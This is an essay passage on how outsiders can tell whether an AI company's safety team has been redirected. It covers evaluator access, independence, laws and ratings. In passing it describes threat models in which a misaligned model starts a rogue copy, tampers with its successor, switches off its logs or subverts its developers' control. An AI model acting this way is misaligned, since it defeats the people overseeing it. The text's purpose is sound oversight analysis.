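Information about internal deployment is especially useful to readers of system cards. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model could start a rogue copy inside the company or tamper with its successor, long before any customer uses it. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff run it. It would help a great deal to know when most employees got access to the model and when the safety team first tested it for misalignment. If employees had been using it for a month before that test, the team was probably scheduling its tests around the launch date.

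Testing time is easier to verify because outside testers can contradict the company. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, METR complained that it had less time to test them than it had for the earlier o1, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also thought more effort would have made the models perform better, so a rushed test can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

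An outsider can compare the old and new versions of a company's commitments. The direction over several revisions matters more than any single change. For example, Anthropic weakened its duty to pause in February 2026 but strengthened outside review of its risk reports in April. A company can also keep a rule's wording but interpret it generously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

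An outsider can learn more from job advertisements, papers and departures together than from any one of them. They could save a company's safety job advertisements for two years and count how many mention launches, but that would cover only vacant posts. Publication counts don't show how staff spend their time, and people resign for many reasons. If a researcher who studied deceptive models left and the company then advertised for someone to reduce needless refusals, the team's agenda would probably have changed along with its staff.

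### Combining the signs

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine several uncertain signs. For each sign, she estimates how likely it would be if the team had been redirected and how likely if it had not, then divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio. She multiplies her starting odds that the team was redirected by each ratio in turn.

Suppose an outsider is watching Birch, the invented company whose model switched off its logs, and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its safety team has been redirected. She then notices three things. All the percentages here are illustrative.

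| What she sees | Chance if redirected | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new system card drops its tests of internal use | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A senior safety researcher resigns | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| The team's papers on long-range risks fall by half | 60% | 20% | 3 |

Her odds become 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that, once we know whether the team was redirected, one sign doesn't make another more likely. Suppose she learns that the researcher who resigned had written most of the papers. The number of papers would almost certainly have fallen after that, say with a 90% chance whether or not the team had been redirected. The ratio for the papers is therefore 1 instead of 3, and the same three signs give odds of only 4 to 1, which lowers the probability that the team was redirected from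 92% to 80%.

The researcher may have resigned because of the redirection, but the ratio for her resignation already accounts for that possibility, so it isn't a reason to restore the third ratio. News coverage is easy to double-count in the same way, since five articles about one leaked memo are still one piece of evidence.

The answer also depends on where the observer started. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against redirection would now be at even odds.

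### Why a costly act tells more than a new title

Suppose Birch now delays a launch by three weeks and publishes the safety finding that caused the delay. If one in ten companies with a redirected team would do this in a given year, compared with four in ten of the others, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. The observer's odds that Birch's team has been redirected fall from 4:1 to 1:1.

If Birch appointed a chief safety officer instead, she should hardly change her mind. The post costs a salary and looks good whether or not the safety team has been redirected, and troubled banks also had chief risk officers. If 50% of companies with redirected teams would create the post, and 60% of other companies would, the likelihood ratio is 5/6, which lowers her probability that Birch's team has been redirected from 80% to about 77%.

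A delayed release is evidence that a company's safety team still works on safety, because a team redirected to product reliability is less likely to find a reason for a delay and less likely to secure one if it does. The company also loses sales while its competitors catch up. But companies delay products for ordinary reasons too, and may prefer to blame safety when a model is late. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can even be good publicity. A delay is therefore better evidence if the company explains what it changed and describes the problem in enough detail for outsiders to look for it.

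Recurring costs are harder to pass off as publicity. In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported on the cost of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack, which the company pays whether or not anybody is watching. The same article notes that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own. Outsiders can infer little from that, because a company would say so both if it had nothing alarming to find and if it wasn't looking.

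### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could see much of what others can only infer from public signs. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements covering four organisations, including METR.

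| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with broad internal access | Its own conclusions. Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitoring | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
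| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

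OpenAI's assessors get more access than most outside testers have had. Transluce can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. It promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to Kolter's committee, which has no known staff to do such work. But at least one of the models Transluce will examine is for internal use only, and the public won't learn what Transluce finds in it.

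The biggest difference is whom assessors can talk to. Somebody investigating redirection would want to ask a researcher what she did last month and whether anyone still works on the project she started in the spring. Apollo has a list of OpenAI employees whom the company has approved for such conversations. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff have to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial, NPR reports, so a worried employee would probably keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four assessors can read the company's Slack messages.

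Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily started the programme and picked credible partners, but like other critics, he thought it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce says the same about its own access.

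Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A six-week or four-month trial is a sensible way to start, and a company has good reasons not to let outsiders read everything at once.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's agreement lets it explain its limitations in public, so outsiders heard about the dispute within weeks instead of reading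 a vague report in the spring.

### What METR's first big report revealed

Anthropic's arrangement has produced more so far, although METR did most of the work before the employee-like access began. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

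The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but readers of the public report could easily have imagined a much lower figure. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. METR (2026) had also found in May that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

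METR's readers face a similar problem, though. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is also a safety argument, though a convenient one for Anthropic.

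A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the missing material, and the company refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Legislators therefore have to trust METR's conclusions, so its independence matters a great deal.

The report doesn't cover how Anthropic's safety staff spend their time, and the assessors at OpenAI aren't studying that question there either. They examine models, tests and monitors, and could report favourably on all three even while the people who built them were moving to launch work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects a wider scope, with embedded evaluators assessing how a company operates and whether it keeps its safety commitments.

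### Who should choose and pay an assessor?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges contends that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

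METR does have some protection. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. It has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But Gyges is right that Anthropic picked its evaluator and can end the arrangement.

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the partner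 in charge of the Anthropic account may still feel dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government money would be better but says neither is available yet.

An experiment with pollution auditors suggests how much these arrangements can matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the existing ones.

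The new rules changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't withhold payment.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because an honest report could now get them into trouble.

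Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so the main comparison can't separate the effects of each. AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors, since a nonprofit such as METR has a public reputation for candour and no fee to lose. But it could lose the access it needs to work on unreleased models. The auditors had a similar worry, because a plant that disliked an honest report could hire somebody else the following year.

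AI companies could copy the central pool fairly easily by paying into a fund that they don't control. Random assignment would be harder while only a handful of organisations can do the work, and METR already serves both companies. Repeat measurements would be hardest. A second inspector can test the same chimney a week later, but nobody can repeat METR's analysis from a redacted report. A second evaluator with the same access could check a sample of the first one's work and report whether it was sound without publishing any secrets.

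OpenAI also reserves the right to individually approve the Transluce staff who visit its offices. Screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but an independent body could do it, so that a company couldn't turn someone away for asking awkward questions.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they govern its use internally and how they handle catastrophic risks from internal deployment. They must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must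 also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

These rules make rewritten commitments and thin testing easier to spot. They help less with internal deployment because the public doesn't see the summaries of internal deployment assessments that companies send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. No provision requires a company to report how many people work on catastrophic risk or how its safety staff spend their time.

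SB 53 also forbids companies to retaliate against whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to deal with it. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

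The act would rarely protect an employee who reported only that her work had been redirected. If Birch told its researcher to drop her log study and work on refusals, she would have a grievance but probably no danger specific enough to report. Precise public promises give staff more to report, because the act bans materially false statements about whether a company follows its published framework. If Birch's framework said that her team investigated such behaviour before every release, she could report that it no longer did. The act does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so it would probably not have protected what Tomek Korbak told METR.

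New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

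The EU's AI Act gives regulators more access to companies but gives the public less information. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials can demand documents and, since August 2026, enforce these duties with fines. Companies that follow the voluntary code send the AI Office a detailed framework and a report on each model, while the public may get only a summary. An official could therefore ask how a safety team's staff and computing power have changed since last year, a question newspapers can't compel a company to answer.

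EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect employees, contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. The rules may protect an OpenAI researcher in Dublin, but one in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

### What safety ratings measure

An outsider short on time could look up a company's grade in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, bases the index on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got higher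 than a D on existential safety.

The index is useful for comparing companies' published commitments and for noticing what they haven't published. A company that refuses to say whether outsiders test its models should get a worse grade than one that explains its arrangements. The index also draws attention to governance, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

The grades are less useful for detecting redirection, because a team can lose half its research time without any of the documents changing. They also predate all the reorganisations of 2026, and the survey answers come from the companies. In responses published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said that outsiders had tested o3 before release, and named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. This was true, but METR complained about how little time it had. The survey rightly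 asked about testers' access time and publication terms too, but graders can't easily check the reply.

Transparency scores have a related weakness. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a separate index, explains that a company can earn a point by disclosing how its web crawler treats sites that don't want to be copied. A similar score for safety teams could give full marks to a company that disclosed that its safety staff spent 90% of their time on launches. Readers would at least learn how the staff spent their time, which they don't know about any company now.

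### Questions to put to a company

A general question such as "Is safety your priority?" will get a yes from everybody. These have answers that somebody could check:

- **What share of the safety team's working time went to launches last quarter, and what was it a year earlier?** An embedded assessor could compare the answer with project records and a sample of staff calendars.
- **When did a safety finding last delay or change a training run or release, and who gave the order?** There should be a dated decision, a name and a record of what changed.
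- **When did most employees get your newest model, and when did you first test it for misalignment?** Access logs and test records would settle both dates.
- **How many days did outside testers have with the version you released?** The testers can confirm the number, if their contracts let them.
- **How much computing power did the safety team request for research unrelated to a launch, and how much did it get?** Allocation records would show the gap.
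- **What were the last five promotions on the safety team for?** A board member or assessor could read the promotion files and publish the reasons without names.
- **Which requests from your outside assessors did you refuse?** Ask the assessors for their list and see whether it matches.
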